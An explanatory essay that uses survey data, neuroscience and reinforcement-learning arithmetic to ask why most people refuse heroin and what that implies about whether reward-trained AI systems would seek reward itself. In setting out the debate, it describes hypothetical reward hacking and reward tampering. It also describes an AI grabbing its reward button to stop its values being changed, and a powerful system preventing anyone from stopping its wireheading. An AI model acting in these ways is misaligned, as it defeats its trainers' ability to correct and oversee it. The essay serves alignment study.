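# Why most people refuse addictive drugs, and what their refusal implies about reward-seeking in AI

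## Reward, wireheading and the question about human drug use

Heroin, cocaine, nicotine and alcohol act on the brain systems that people and other animals use to learn which actions are worth repeating. Most adults have heard that heroin feels intensely good, and a determined buyer can usually find some. Most people still do not want it, and many would say it doesn't tempt them at all. Engineers train many AI systems with a form of reward, and researchers disagree about whether a capable system trained this way would come to want the reward itself. People's lack of interest in heroin has become evidence in that dispute.

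### How many people use heroin

SAMHSA's *Release of the 2025 National Survey on Drug Use and Health* (2026), from the US federal agency that runs the country's main household survey on drugs, puts the number of people aged 12 or older who used heroin in 2025 at 581,000, or about one in 500. Only 2.2% had ever used it, according to SAMHSA's detailed tables, against 14.1% for cocaine. The agency's estimates for 2025 differ enormously from one substance to the next:

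| Substance | Used in the past month | Used for the first time in the past year |
|---|---|---|
| Alcohol | 129.1 million | 4.3 million |
| Marijuana | 43.8 million | 2.4 million |
| Nicotine (vaping) | 29.3 million | 4.2 million |
| Cocaine | 2.0 million | 479,000 |
| Heroin | 412,000 | 5,000 |

The heroin figures are too low, though probably not by enough to matter here. A household survey misses many people who live on the street or in jail. Illegally made fentanyl, a much stronger opioid, has also displaced heroin in much of the American supply. Filter's *SAMHSA Reframes National Drug Use Survey, Leaves Fentanyl Problem Intact* notes that the agency's own report describes its estimate of 768,000 fentanyl users as almost certainly too low. *Comparison of heroin and fentanyl use in US nationally representative surveys* compares 2022 data from the household survey and a second national survey.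 Past-year use of either drug was 0.52% in the household survey and 1.05% in the other, so even the higher estimate implies that about 99 people in 100 used neither.

However, not everyone who abstains from a drug has refused it, since many people have never had the chance to take it. Among American 12th graders in 2022, 12% thought heroin would be fairly or very easy to get, compared with 78% for alcohol, according to Drug Policy Facts. *Harm reduction in the Heartland* comes closer to measuring refusal. In its Nebraska survey, 8.7% of respondents said they could obtain heroin and 0.7% had ever used it. Even if all of those users were among the people with access, more than nine in ten people with access had never tried it. These are self-reports from one state, and people who believe they could obtain heroin may never have been offered it.

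Most people do not refuse every addictive drug. In the 2025 survey, 56% of people aged 12 or older had used alcohol, nicotine or an illicit drug in the past month. Any explanation of why people refuse heroin also has to fit the fact that most of them use other drugs.

### Reward signals and two ways of learning from them

A reward signal is an internal quantity that strengthens whatever thoughts or actions came before it. Reinforcement learning is learning in which such a signal adjusts behaviour. In a brain, the signal is electrical and chemical activity, and in AI training it is a number that a program or a human judge supplies. In slides from 2026, the philosopher de Font Reaulx describes the brain's signal as innate, simple and scalar (it varies only in amount).

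*Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), an essay by the AI researcher Alex Turner that figures heavily in this dispute, gives the example of someone who goes out for pizza with friends after work. The first bite releases reward in the brain, and a process called credit assignment then determines which thoughts and actions the reward will strengthen. These might include "the pizza shop is nearby", "it'll be fun to see my friends" and the movement of hand to wallet. Those that are strengthened become more likely on the next similar evening. None of these thoughts is about reward, but if the diner had been thinking "this pizza is going to be so rewarding", that thought could have been strengthened too.

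The simplest version of the arithmetic fits on a line. Let V be the value that the learner has stored for going into the pizza shop, r the reward that the meal delivers, and α a learning rate between 0 and 1. After each visit the learner updates:

V ← V + α(r − V)

Suppose V starts at 0, the pizza is worth 10 and α is 0.2. V rises to 2 after one visit, 3.6 after two and 4.88 after three, then gradually approaches 10. Researchers call the difference in the brackets the reward prediction error. It is large while the pizza is a surprise and falls to zero once the learner fully expects it.

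Learning of this kind is model-free, meaning that it strengthens past behaviour without representing why that behaviour was rewarded. Tomasik (2014), an essayist who has written on wireheading in animals and machines, gives the example of a crayfish that learns to avoid the part of its tank where it receives shocks. Model-based learning predicts the results of possible actions and chooses among them. The two kinds of learner respond differently to new information. If the diner heard that the shop gave forty people food poisoning yesterday, a purely model-free learner in the diner's position would still walk in, because its stored value for the shop is as high as ever and only bad meals can lower it. A model-based learner would predict a night of vomiting and walk past. If a friend raves about a new place across town, a model-free learner feels no attraction because it has no stored value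 for the place, whereas a model-based learner can work out that the trip would be worth it.

People learn in both ways, but their abstinence from heroin is puzzling only because they can plan. A model-free learner that has never tried heroin has not learned to seek it, so its abstinence needs no special explanation. A person who can plan knows from others that the drug would produce a large reward and could act on that knowledge, but usually does not.

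Being able to plan doesn't determine a learner's goals. Tomasik points out that a learner might use its model of the world to get more of a simple signal, such as a sweet taste. It might also use that model to bring about states of the world it cares about, such as its children being safe. Much of the disagreement over drugs is about which description fits people better.

### Wireheading, reward-seeking, hacking and tampering

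Wireheading means raising one's own reward signal directly, without the events it normally responds to. AISafety.info, an introductory website on AI safety, illustrates this with a counter in the agent's head that registers how satisfied the agent is. Wireheading turns the counter up directly, while the agent's goals in the world remain unmet. The word comes from experiments in which rats could press a lever to stimulate their own brains through an electrode.

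An agent is a reward-seeker if it chooses actions because it expects them to raise the reward signal itself. Turner proposes a test for a strong form of reward-seeking, in which the agent must reliably prefer the reward without the pizza to eating the pizza without the reward.

AI researchers also use the terms "reward hacking" and "reward tampering", and a robot that Turner describes helps to show the difference. A trainer presses a button that delivers reward each time the robot puts trash in a can. If the robot starts tipping the can over and refilling it with the same trash, it is reward hacking, which means scoring well on the measure used in training or testing without doing the intended task. The button still works as the trainer built it, but the robot earns reward for refilling the can. If the robot instead grabs the button and presses it, it is reward tampering, which means interfering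 with the process that computes or delivers the reward. Reward tampering is the AI counterpart of wireheading, though usage is loose and some writers treat the two terms as near-synonyms.

Hacking and tampering are behaviors, and a system can do either without seeking reward. The can-tipping robot may just be repeating a movement that earned reward before. A robot that seizes the button might also have another purpose. Quintin Pope, a researcher whom Turner quotes, says an AI would probably want control of the button so that nobody could change its values in ways it would not endorse. Pope classes this as power-seeking.

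Tomasik counts both drugs and electrical brain stimulation as ways of faking reward signals. By that definition, taking heroin is a crude form of wireheading. But people also take heroin to dull pain, to keep a partner company or to stop feeling sick, so the number of heroin users is at best a rough guide to how many people seek reward for its own sake.

### What the drugs do

Neuroscientists have concentrated on dopamine, a chemical that cells in the midbrain release into the nucleus accumbens and other regions involved in motivation. These cells fire faster when an outcome is better than expected and slower when it is worse, which is roughly how the bracketed term in the formula above behaves. With ordinary rewards, this faster firing fades as the outcome becomes familiar. A drug that raises dopamine chemically can keep producing something like a "better than expected" signal even when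 the user knows what to expect.

The four drugs raise dopamine in different ways. Heroin turns into morphine and related compounds in the body, which attach to opioid receptors, the sites on nerve cells where the body's own painkilling chemicals act. In the midbrain, this quiets the cells that normally inhibit dopamine cells; elsewhere, it relieves pain and produces much of the pleasure. Cocaine blocks the transporter protein that clears away released dopamine, so the dopamine lingers. Nicotine stimulates dopamine cells through receptors for another chemical messenger, acetylcholine. Alcohol, the least selective of the four, strengthens the brain's main inhibitory messenger, weakens its main excitatory one and triggers the release of the body's own opioids, and dopamine rises as a result.

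Many neuroscientists connect dopamine more closely with learning and wanting than with enjoyment. Turner does not know how pleasure and reward prediction error are related in the brain, but doubts that they are the same thing. "Heroin feels wonderful" and "heroin strongly reinforces the actions that led to it" are therefore separate claims. A person who has only heard about heroin can know that it feels wonderful without the drug ever having reinforced their actions.

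The body adjusts to repeated drug use. Tolerance means that the same dose has less effect. Withdrawal is the illness that follows when a regular user stops or cuts down. Heroin withdrawal causes aches, sweating, diarrhoea and sleeplessness, and alcohol withdrawal sometimes causes seizures that can kill.

Pharmacologists use "dependence" for the bodily state in which stopping a drug brings on withdrawal, while psychiatrists have used it as a diagnosis of harmful drug use that is hard to stop. In the fourth edition of the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual, a patient had to meet three of seven criteria within a year, among them tolerance, withdrawal, failed attempts to cut down and continued use despite harm. The fifth edition, from 2013, replaced that diagnosis with substance use disorder, which requires two of eleven criteria and is graded from mild to severe. The newer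 diagnosis is broader, so rates of dependence from the 1990s are not directly comparable with rates of substance use disorder from the 2020s. A patient who takes morphine exactly as prescribed may develop tolerance and withdrawal without having the disorder, because the manual does not count those two criteria in such cases.

SAMHSA estimates that 44.6 million Americans aged 12 or older, or 15.3% of that age group, met the criteria for a substance use disorder in 2025. Of these, 25.7 million had an alcohol use disorder and 4.0 million had an opioid use disorder.

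### Two readings of the refusal

On the values reading, people refuse drugs mainly because drug use would damage, or at least not serve, the things they care about, such as their families and their work. Most would turn down even a cheap, reliable drug.

One explanation is that people refuse drugs mainly because tolerance, harm, price, stigma and the law make drugs poor sources of reward. If so, many people who now refuse drugs would accept them if those drawbacks shrank enough.

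AI researchers argue about this because people are the best-known example of capable learners shaped by reward. Some textbook reinforcement learning methods are guaranteed to find the behaviour that earns the most reward. Turner considers what would happen if a person learned by one of these methods, value iteration, which keeps a table of values for every situation and repeatedly passes each value back to the situations that lead to it. If cocaine on the other side of the world were rewarding enough, its value would eventually reach the person's current situation, and they would set off to get it. People do not behave like this. Turner's explanation is that real learners do not try every action, and that they acquire values along the way, such as caring about dogs, which count against becoming a person who wireheads. He expects something similar of AI systems. Someone who thinks people refuse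 drugs because of the harm to the rest of their lives can answer that cocaine is not very rewarding once that harm is subtracted.

Human behavior provides evidence for both sides. Turner also writes that the strongest remaining evidence for agents valuing reward in itself is that some people strongly do, and many others seem to do so weakly. Turner thinks most people who were not badly hungry would choose the pleasure of eating pizza over a pizza that gave them no pleasure.

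In 2023 Turner clarified in a note added to the essay that it addresses model-free policy gradient methods, a family of training algorithms that make rewarded actions more likely without requiring the system to predict the results of those actions. People deciding whether to try heroin can and do predict the results. Turner has looked at a few model-based designs and thinks the main lessons carry over, but reward-seeking is most plausible in a planner that understands where its reward comes from, and that case needs a separate argument.

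Which reading is right matters a great deal if AI systems become powerful. An AI that tampered with its reward and then sat idle would be useless and fairly harmless. AISafety.info describes a worse possibility, in which a powerful system acts to prevent anyone from stopping its wireheading. If the values reading is right about people, and if AI systems acquire values in a similar way, a system might leave its reward alone even when tampering was easy. The costs reading gives no reason to expect this, because on that reading restraint depends on the drawbacks of getting the reward. The two readings' predictions about people differ most clearly when a drug is cheap, legal and easy to get, or when someone takes it for reasons unrelated to wanting it.

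## The reading that people refuse drugs because of their values

Most people who turn down heroin would probably explain their refusal, if pressed, by what the drug would do to their lives, such as costing them their job, frightening their children or making them someone they don't want to be. On the values reading, this answer is roughly right. Learning from reward has given these people things to care about, and they judge an offer of more reward by how it would affect those things. Alex Turner makes this case in general form. Steven Byrnes, who researches the safety of AI systems that would learn as brains do, adds a mechanism that explains why knowing about a drug is so different from having taken it.

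### Reward as a cause of values

In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner argues that reward shapes how a learner thinks but need not make the learner want reward. He compares reward to a chisel that cuts grooves in the learner's thinking. He thinks it is misleading to describe reward as a measure of how good each outcome is, or the learner as trying to collect as much reward as possible, as textbooks often do.

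He suggests replacing the word "reward" with the duller "cognition-updater" and then reconsidering the robot that earns reward for putting trash in a can. Suppose the robot correctly works out that its trainer's button triggers an update, and considers pressing the button itself. The only effect of pressing it would be that credit assignment made the robot more likely to press it again. The robot's past rewards strengthened thoughts about trash, such as recognising it and carrying it to the can, but not thoughts about obtaining updates. The robot therefore has no motive to obtain one, even though it knows how the button works.

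One objection is that thoughts about reward might arise early. If the robot thought "putting this away will get me reward" and then did so, the experience would strengthen that thought along with the rest. Turner replies that a robot working in a blue room might equally think "putting this away will lead to the wall being blue", and he sees no more reason to expect the one thought than the other.

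This comparison is weaker than it first looks, because the blue walls are in only one room, while reward comes with every task. Turner raises a version of this problem himself. If a system trains on both mazes and sonnets, each task strengthens its own narrow habits, but both could strengthen any thinking about reward. He responds that training selects just as strongly for agents that do the rewarded activities, and that wanting reward is only one of the motives that would lead an agent to do them. That is true, but it does not show which motive training on many kinds of task would favour.

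Another objection is that training keeps whatever earns high reward, so it should produce agents that want reward. Turner points out that selecting for something doesn't guarantee an agent that wants it. Evolution selected people for passing on their genes, but people don't organise their lives around passing on as many as possible. He adds that selection for reward is equally strong selection for anything that always accompanies reward. If an agent earns reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, then training favours seekers of reward, the goal and red things equally. This is a good argument against inferring reward-seeking from high scores in training, but it gives no particular reason to expect one of the other motives instead.

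Turner uses drugs to test the textbook guarantee described earlier, under which a person would cross the world for cocaine. The guarantee implies that your learning algorithm can force you to become an addict, which Turner thinks is obviously false. An AI that tried every action at least once would quickly kill itself, so capable learners explore selectively and can leave wireheading untried.

Turner also explains why a learner would choose not to try the button. An agent that cares about getting trash into cans, and that understands its own training, can foresee that pressing the button would make it care about the button instead. The trash would then stay on the floor, so the agent doesn't press the button. Turner thinks this reasoning works for most goals, and for people too. Someone who loves their dog can foresee that they might become an addict who would neglect it.

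The values reading covers only learners that came to care about other things before encountering the reward and can predict what the reward would do to them. In a footnote, Turner advises parents to keep cocaine away from their children until the children can model the consequences of addiction. An infant cares about few things that the drug could threaten and doesn't know what the drug is doing, so little would oppose the reinforcement. For the same reason, Turner would keep the reward button away from an AI early in its training.

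Turner says he holds his model weakly. He expects generally intelligent learners to have some secondary interest in reward, and he accepts that AIXI, a theoretical agent defined to maximise reward, would wirehead. He thinks AIXI is irrelevant to the systems people will train, but some critics think practical model-based learners would pursue reward too.

### Shard theory

Shard theory, developed by Turner and Quintin Pope, is a broader account of motivation based on the same idea. A shard is a learned motive that becomes active in situations like the ones that formed it. For example, a person's concern for a friend's opinion might be strong at a party and have no influence while they are doing their taxes. On this view, a person's values are a collection of such motives, and the person is not maximising any single underlying quantity.

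Pope said on AXRP, Daniel Filan's podcast about AI alignment, that people's values affect their plans in two ways. Values affect which plans people think of. People thinking about how to get someone's mother out of a burning building imagine a fire crew rescuing her, and don't think of using an explosion to get her body out. Values also affect how people rank the plans they have thought of. On this account, people rarely think of taking heroin tonight, and they rank it below their other options if a friend proposes it. This fits the many people who say that heroin doesn't tempt them and who don't seem to be resisting an urge.

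People also have preferences about how their own motives change. Pope's example is a pill that makes someone better at programming in JavaScript than in Python. Most programmers would accept it, but they would be warier of a pill that stopped them being a good person. Addiction changes what a person cares about, so on Pope's account it is the kind of change people refuse. He also thinks other people's reactions help determine which of our motives we endorse. Stigma, one of the drawbacks of drugs on the costs reading, may therefore have helped create some of these values.

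Pope says most of this learning happens within a single lifetime. In his account, the brain learns to predict its next sensory inputs, much as a language model learns to predict text, and a smaller amount of reinforcement learning then directs the result. He says the genome specifies how the cortex is wired at birth, but that this specification contains little information about behaviour. If he is right, people have to learn most of their reasons for refusing heroin.

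In a discussion of a critique of shard theory, the commenter GeneSmith made the connection with wireheading explicit. GeneSmith argued that millions of people must know that electrodes in the brain's reward centres could give them enormous pleasure, and that many could afford the surgery and full-time carers, yet GeneSmith knew of nobody who had done it for recreation. GeneSmith's explanation is that children form their shards in surroundings that offer few chances to wirehead, so by adulthood most situations activate at least one shard that has nothing to gain from wireheading.

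The critic, who has written a book on the evolutionary psychology of consumer behaviour, replied that people hack their reward systems all the time, with billions spending hours a day on social media, television and video games. He said a theory of human motivation also has to explain why some people become addicted to fentanyl and others do not. GeneSmith granted that people wirehead to some degree on this broad definition, but still thought shard theory explained better than the alternatives why it is comparatively rare.

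The point about individual differences is harder to answer. Shard theory can explain any outcome after the fact, by assuming that people who abstain had protective shards and people who become addicted had weaker or different ones. To predict who will refuse, a shard theorist would need a way to identify people's shards before they encounter the drug. GeneSmith conceded that the theory is incomplete without an account of how genes produce the differences among people.

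### Why hearing about cocaine has so little effect

Byrnes has never taken cocaine. When he considers trying it, he is confident that it would give him very intense feelings, yet imagining it leaves him close to neutral. His explanation of the gap treats the brain as a model-based learner that makes decisions in roughly this order:

1. A plan comes to mind, together with some of what the person expects to follow from it.
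2. The brain scores the plan with the valuations it has learned so far. AI researchers call this store of valuations the value function.
3. If the plan scores better than the alternatives, the person carries it out.
4. Reward arrives or fails to arrive, and credit assignment adjusts the valuation of whatever the person had in mind at the time.

The learner cannot ask its reward system hypothetical questions, a crucial restriction that Byrnes explains in an earlier essay, *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*. It finds out how rewarding something is only when the reward comes, like a person who expects to be bored by a film the second time and then enjoys it more. Byrnes pictures an agent with desires and a little demon that edits them. If the agent's desire for an outcome was 10 points and the outcome delivers a reward of −5, the demon notices the mismatch and turns the desire down.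 The demon understands nothing about the world and reacts only to mismatches. Reading that cocaine is wonderful delivers no cocaine reward, so the demon has nothing to correct.

In the earlier example, a friend's recommendation was enough to make the trip to the pizza shop across town attractive because the listener had eaten pizza before. "Eating good pizza" already had a high valuation, which carried over to the new plan. Someone who has never been high has no such valuation for "being high on cocaine", so a recommendation has much less effect. Byrnes's account seems to imply that praise for cocaine should have more effect on people who have enjoyed similar drugs.

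Whether a planner tampers with its reward also depends on how it scores the futures it imagines. Abram Demski, a researcher whom Byrnes quotes, describes a planner with a box that produces its reward. If the planner predicts what the box will output under each plan and chooses the plan with the highest output, it will tamper with the box as soon as it can, because a rigged box outputs more. If it instead scores each imagined future with the current box, a future with a rigged box gets no extra reward for the rigging. Byrnes thinks people are closer to this second design, although their experiences gradually alter the box.

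The cocaine example only partly supports the values reading. It shows how a person could know about a large reward without being drawn to it, but that person might lack experience of the drug rather than hold values that oppose it. Byrnes goes further in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), a reply to a proposal by the reinforcement learning pioneers David Silver and Richard Sutton. Many people, he writes, avoid highly addictive drugs in advance because they do not want to become addicted. The reward function would assign a high reward to taking the drug, but the value function assigns it a negative value, and people act on the value function.

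Some people even change how rewarding a drug is for them to fit their values. An alcoholic may take disulfiram, which makes drinking unpleasant, and someone addicted to opioids may take naltrexone, which blocks the drug's effects. Inexperience can't explain these choices, since these people know exactly what the drug feels like and their other concerns still lead them to give up the reward. But they also know from experience how the drug has harmed them, so a defender of the costs reading could say that they are getting rid of a source of reward that now does them too much harm.

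Byrnes calls avoiding heroin an example of goal misgeneralization, meaning that the learner has acquired goals that don't match the reward that trained it. It seems sensible to people because they are the learners. An engineer who had written the reward function would see a system that turned down what it was supposed to pursue and then edited its own reward. The engineer would find it hard to predict what such a system would try to do.

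### What one dose changes

The update rule from the pizza example, V ← V + α(r − V), shows how a learner can be steadily abstinent and still vulnerable. Suppose the learning rate α is 0.5 and a dose of a drug delivers a reward r of 10. The person's alternative for the evening is dinner with friends, which they value at 4.

If the person has never taken the drug, V is 0, so they choose dinner, which has a value of 4. They will keep choosing dinner for decades, because the rule changes V only after a dose. But suppose the person takes the drug once for some other reason, such as a dare. V becomes 0 + 0.5 × (10 − 0) = 5, which is higher than dinner's 4, so they now choose the drug. A second dose raises V to 7.5 and a third to 8.75.

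The drug's reward was 10 all along, and the person may have known it. Their view of dinner has not changed either. The only difference is that they have now taken the drug once, so a long record of abstinence is weak evidence of what the same person would do after a dose. People judge the first dose by valuations the drug has not yet changed, but taking it changes how they judge later doses. Byrnes describes wireheading and addiction as attractors for this reason.

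The abstinence is less fragile when the person has better alternatives. If dinner with friends were worth 8, one dose would raise the drug's value only to 5, and the person would go back to their friends. They would have to take two more doses, for reasons other than wanting them, before the drug was worth more to them than dinner. The drug's value would never exceed that of an alternative worth more than 10.

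Now suppose the person can foresee addiction and counts it as −6. The plan to take the drug then scores −6 before the first dose and 5 − 6 = −1 after it, so even the original dinner, worth 4, scores higher both times. This person's values protect them, whereas only inexperience protected the person in the first version. An observer couldn't tell the two people apart until each had taken a dose.

The example leaves out a lot, including that real drugs become less rewarding with tolerance and that some people dislike their first dose. Nobody has compared anyone's α for heroin with the value of their friendships, either. With these numbers, a single dose captures anyone with modest alternatives, which is probably too pessimistic. In the American household survey, about eleven times as many people had ever tried heroin as had used it in 2025, so most living people who have tried it did not use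 it that year.

### Weak and strong wireheading drives

People can refuse drugs because of their values and still care about reward. Byrnes distinguishes a weak wireheading drive from a strong one. An agent with the weak drive wants a higher reward signal, other things equal, while an agent with the strong drive would do anything to get one, because nothing else matters to it. If the desire to feel good is a rough human counterpart of these drives, almost everyone has the weak drive and almost nobody has the strong one, though Byrnes warns that the correspondence is loose.

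He thinks learners avoid the strong drive automatically, because credit assignment only has to attach some positive value, at least once, to something other than reward or feeling good. Any child who has come to like their grandmother meets this condition. The weak drive is much harder to avoid, because once a learner has a concept of its own reward, that concept will sometimes be in mind when reward arrives and will pick up some of the credit.

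*Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* gives several reasons why the reward signal's share of the credit may be small. One is that the signal arrives too late to receive much credit if credit goes mainly to whatever comes slightly before an unexpected reward.

Another is a pattern that Byrnes calls "finders keepers". A child learns early that candy is rewarding and only later, if ever, that certain signals in the brain accompany it. Suppose the child values candy at 10, equal to the reward it delivers. When the update rule is extended to several cues, the prediction is usually the sum of their values. If the grown child eats candy while thinking about brain signals, the error is 10 − (10 + 0) = 0, so the idea of brain signals gains no value. Psychologists call this blocking. The brain may also give credit more readily to simple sensory patterns, such as the look and taste of candy,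 than to abstract ideas, although Byrnes says he is still confused about how this would work.

The arguments from timing and finders keepers apply best to ordinary rewards, which can be credited to a visible source such as candy. With a drug, the most obvious source is the drug itself, so a new user may come to want heroin, as the child wants candy, without developing any interest in reward as such.

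The weak drive for reward leaves room for the reading that people refuse because of the harm drugs cause. A person who wants more reward, other things equal, has some reason to accept a drug that would leave their health, family and work untouched. Heroin can seriously damage all three. Whether that person would accept a harmless drug depends on how strong the weak drive is compared with everything else they care about, which Byrnes's account does not quantify.

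### Whether evolution explains the reluctance

A commenter on *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* also had no wish to take cocaine, but drew a different lesson from that. The commenter argued that if people learned only from their own rewards during their own lifetimes, they would be drawn to wireheading. Since they mostly aren't, the commenter concluded that something else must have made them care about the real world, most likely evolution.

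In an environment where any mistake is fatal, individuals can't learn by trial and error, but evolution can, because the process continues after one creature dies. On this reading, people mostly carry out strategies that evolution discovered, then strategies that culture discovered, and add only a little through individual learning. An AI that learned solely from its own reward would lack those inherited strategies.

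According to the reader, such an AI would also become less attached to the world as it became more intelligent. For example, an agent might receive reward whenever someone presses a button. If it were very dim, it would be satisfied with videos of the button. A slightly more intelligent agent would care about the real button, as its designers wanted. An agent slightly more intelligent than that would realise that a wire runs from the button to its reward circuit, and it would start to care about the wire.

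Byrnes disputes both ends of the progression. An agent that keeps learning gets no reward after watching a video of the button, so it soon stops valuing the videos. He compares it to a jazz lover who puts on a record while depressed, feels nothing, and probably doesn't bother next time. An agent can also understand the wire completely without wanting to touch it. If the agent thinks that pressing the working button is the best thing in the world, then cutting into the wall and shorting the wire would destroy the button and leave the agent no longer caring about it. Both results are bad by the agent's current values. Byrnes accepts that an agent that had once shorted the wire would want to do it again, but he denies that anyone gets hooked on a drug by understanding how it works. He adds that he likes to think he is fairly smart, and he still doesn't want highly addictive drugs.

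In Byrnes's view, evolution instead built the reward function, which includes innate drives such as a fear of heights. Ordinary learning then turns that fear into flexible ways of avoiding cliffs. Evolution also supplied some reflexes that need no learning, such as vomiting. Byrnes agrees that imitation and culture matter a great deal, but he thinks people imitate others because they want to, and that they want to because of their history of reward.

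Human abstinence can't settle the disagreement, because both sides predict it, but the evolutionary explanation is harder to apply to heroin. Syringes and purified opioids are too recent for people to have evolved a specific aversion to them, so the inherited attachment to real outcomes would have to be general enough to work against temptations that no ancestor faced. Byrnes's explanation requires only that people who have not tried a drug have not learned to want it. The clearest test would be an artificial learner with no evolutionary history. If the evolutionary explanation is right, the learner should move towards its own reward as it becomes more capable. Byrnes would expect it to carry on as before unless it happened to sample the reward directly.

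Another commenter described a captured Communist revolutionary who chooses to die under torture rather than reveal a secret. The commenter suspected that evolution had given people something like goals about the state of the world, which are partly learned and sometimes become fixed. Byrnes replied that keeping the secret also brings reward, because people have an innate drive to feel liked and admired, and that the prisoner does whatever seems most motivating on balance. This reply still explains the choice through reinforcement learning, but it makes the values reading less distinct from an explanation based on reward. If admiration counts as reward, a person who refuses heroin to keep their family's respect is partly choosing one reward over another.

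A participant in the same discussion doubted that the refusal would last, because they found it plausible that people would want to wirehead after enough reflection. They gave two reasons for not wireheading yet. They were unsure what they ought to value, and wireheading now would mean giving up a longer and better version later, when they had more resources and security. They expected both reasons to disappear eventually.

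## The reading that drugs are refused because they are poor sources of reward

On this reading, refusing heroin is a sensible way to pursue pleasure, because users tend to lose their health, money and friends, which are also sources of pleasure. A person who cared only about feeling good might well refuse heroin if they could plan ahead. One commenter on LessWrong, a forum where AI researchers argue about these questions, suspected that many people would try wireheading if they could do it reliably, and thought that people who avoid drugs do so largely because drugs are a bad way to get reward.

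### Prudence and tasty food

A commenter on Turner's essay made the case in more detail. Turner had given the example of crossing the world for cocaine, and the commenter pointed out that some people do travel abroad for easier or better access to drugs. Some users become addicted, perhaps because they misjudged the long-term consequences or gave the future too little weight, and others use drugs lightly for years. People who abstain don't know how a drug would affect them, and they would risk illness, addiction and arrest by trying it. The commenter thought this was enough to explain why fairly rational people, especially cautious ones, stay away.

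Patterns of drug use fit this explanation. Far more Americans drink alcohol than use heroin. Alcohol is legal, cheap and socially accepted, and most drinkers do not have an alcohol use disorder. People evidently have no general objection to improving their mood with a chemical. But a glass of wine threatens very little that people care about, so the values reading fits equally well.

The commenter thought delicious food was a better example of human wireheading than drugs, because it is legal, hardly anyone disapproves of it, and people pursue it everywhere. Turner called this a good but weak point, and said it slightly raised his probability that an AI would care a lot about reward for its own sake. But he replied that many people, himself included, don't care very much about delicious food, and that hardly anyone makes it their main purpose in life. He would expect this if reward were a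 secondary goal.

Turner's answer is a weaker objection than it seems, because people get full. A planner who cared only about pleasure would stop eating once the next bite was no longer enjoyable and do something else. The commenter granted that few people make themselves vomit to eat more, though someone devoted to the pleasure of food might. But vomiting is unpleasant and dangerous, so even someone who cared only about pleasure might avoid it.

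The commenter added that brains find other things rewarding besides food, and that much of what people do is for acceptance and status. A life that isn't organised around food might still be organised around reward. With this point, the costs reading can survive Turner's answer, but it becomes much harder to test. If friendship, admiration and a child's success all count as reward, almost any life is spent pursuing it. According to de Font Reaulx, the underlying difficulty is that any account of reward in people must treat it as both simple enough to match an innate signal and something of basic value that the agent is trying to achieve. Counting more human goals as reward makes it less like the simple signal that heroin raises.

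Other commenters pointed to obesity, arguing that food has become far more rewarding since the start of the twentieth century and that people have responded by overeating. One called this wireheading in a weak sense. Strictly, eating a doughnut that tastes much better than its nutritional value warrants is closer to reward hacking than to wireheading, because taste is still responding to food. But overeating is good evidence that people will indulge in a pleasure much more once it is cheap, legal and harmless in the short run, even when many of them wish they wouldn't.

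### Whether planners pursue reward

In a 2023 note, Turner limited his essay to model-free methods, and two of his critics think this leaves out the cases that matter. Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, argues that people plan, and that a planner pursues reward if it is intelligent and knowledgeable enough. Seth Herd, who has published research on dopamine and human decision-making, agrees, and thinks people already pursue reward but do it badly.

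Gwern's main example is AlphaZero, a program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself. It has a neural network that estimates how promising a position is, and a search procedure that looks ahead through possible moves. It receives a reward only for winning. A player might learn that capturing pieces usually leads to a win and come to value captures for their own sake. But a program that searches far enough ahead will detect captures that lead to a loss and avoid them. Gwern notes that programs with this kind of search would give up pieces or territory when they were ahead to make the win safer, because a narrow win earned as much reward as a lopsided one.

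If people plan in the same way, their attachments could be like those captures. A person might value friends because friends have usually been rewarding, but drop them after seeing a way to get more reward without them.

Turner agrees that a system optimises reward if most of its decision-making comes from searching for actions that lead to high reward. He denies that AlphaZero is such a system, because it relies so heavily on its network's learned estimates. In a footnote to the revised essay on his website, he suggests that the key factor is probably how much of the computation is search done at the time of the decision. Gwern replies that the network only stores the results of earlier searches to save time, and that further search and play correct its mistakes.

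Gwern seems to be right about board games, but the correction he describes depends on experience that abstainers lack. AlphaZero played millions of games, and each one ended in a win, a loss or a draw that it could learn from. Someone who never takes heroin because they greatly underestimate its reward doesn't get the experience that would correct their estimate.

Gwern also argues that model-free training can produce a learner that plans. Suppose a network has to choose between two levers, and only the left one gives a reward. A simple network learns to pull the left lever. If training then stops and the reward moves to the right lever, it keeps pulling the left one indefinitely. A network with a memory of its past rewards, trained while the reward switched levers from time to time, will pull the wrong lever perhaps five times and then change over, with no further training. Both networks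 were trained with a model-free method, but the one with a memory has learned to work out where the reward is.

This is a strong objection to the claim that model-free training cannot produce reward-seekers, but it is weaker evidence about drugs, because the levers offer only reward. A person choosing between heroin and their family has something other than reward to lose, and the lever task cannot show how a learner would make that choice.

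### Whether people are bad at pursuing reward

Herd has to explain why people often seem to choose against reward. They sacrifice themselves for others, and they usually say they would refuse the philosopher Robert Nozick's experience machine, which would give them a simulated life of wonderful experiences. Herd proposes that people estimate future reward crudely, by imagining a few vivid outcomes and roughly averaging how good or bad each seems. Someone considering the machine pictures their abandoned family, and this terrible image outweighs all the pleasures they would have inside. Herd expects more rational and capable people to make fewer such errors and to pursue reward more strictly.

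This may not be an error, though. The person would not feel their family's grief inside the machine, and probably knows it. They refuse because the grief matters to them now, which fits the values reading. Another commenter gives a neater case with two buttons. Both make a rabbit disappear and give you a pill that makes you forget what you did, but one causes the rabbit pain. Your future feelings are the same either way, and most people would still choose the painless button. Herd could say that people get a small reward at the moment of choosing kindly. That might be true, but it makes caring about the rabbit part of the reward.

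A different commenter doubted that intelligence leads people towards reward, since very capable people often choose what they hold dear over pleasure. Even if clever people were slightly more drawn to pleasure, that would not make it the true goal of everyone's choices, just as a slight preference among clever people for classical music over K-pop would not mean that K-pop fans are making a mistake. The commenter also argued that a consistent hedonist has to give up pleasure now for the sake of a distant future self, which can feel almost like living for someone else. Anyone who can do that can care about something other than their own present pleasure, and might use the same ability to care about entirely different things.

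Herd accepts that the evidence is thin. In October 2024, a forum user asked him for proofs or experiments showing which learners pursue reward. Herd gave a theoretical answer and said he was not sure how anyone would test the claim in people.

Turner has since given up one argument from *Reward is not the optimization target*, which compared early thoughts about reward to thoughts about a blue wall. In December 2025, he wrote that he had failed to appreciate that language models already know about reward when reinforcement learning begins, so training could strengthen thoughts about it. He now thinks an AI is more likely to pursue reward directly than he thought in 2022, though he still does not expect this to happen spontaneously.

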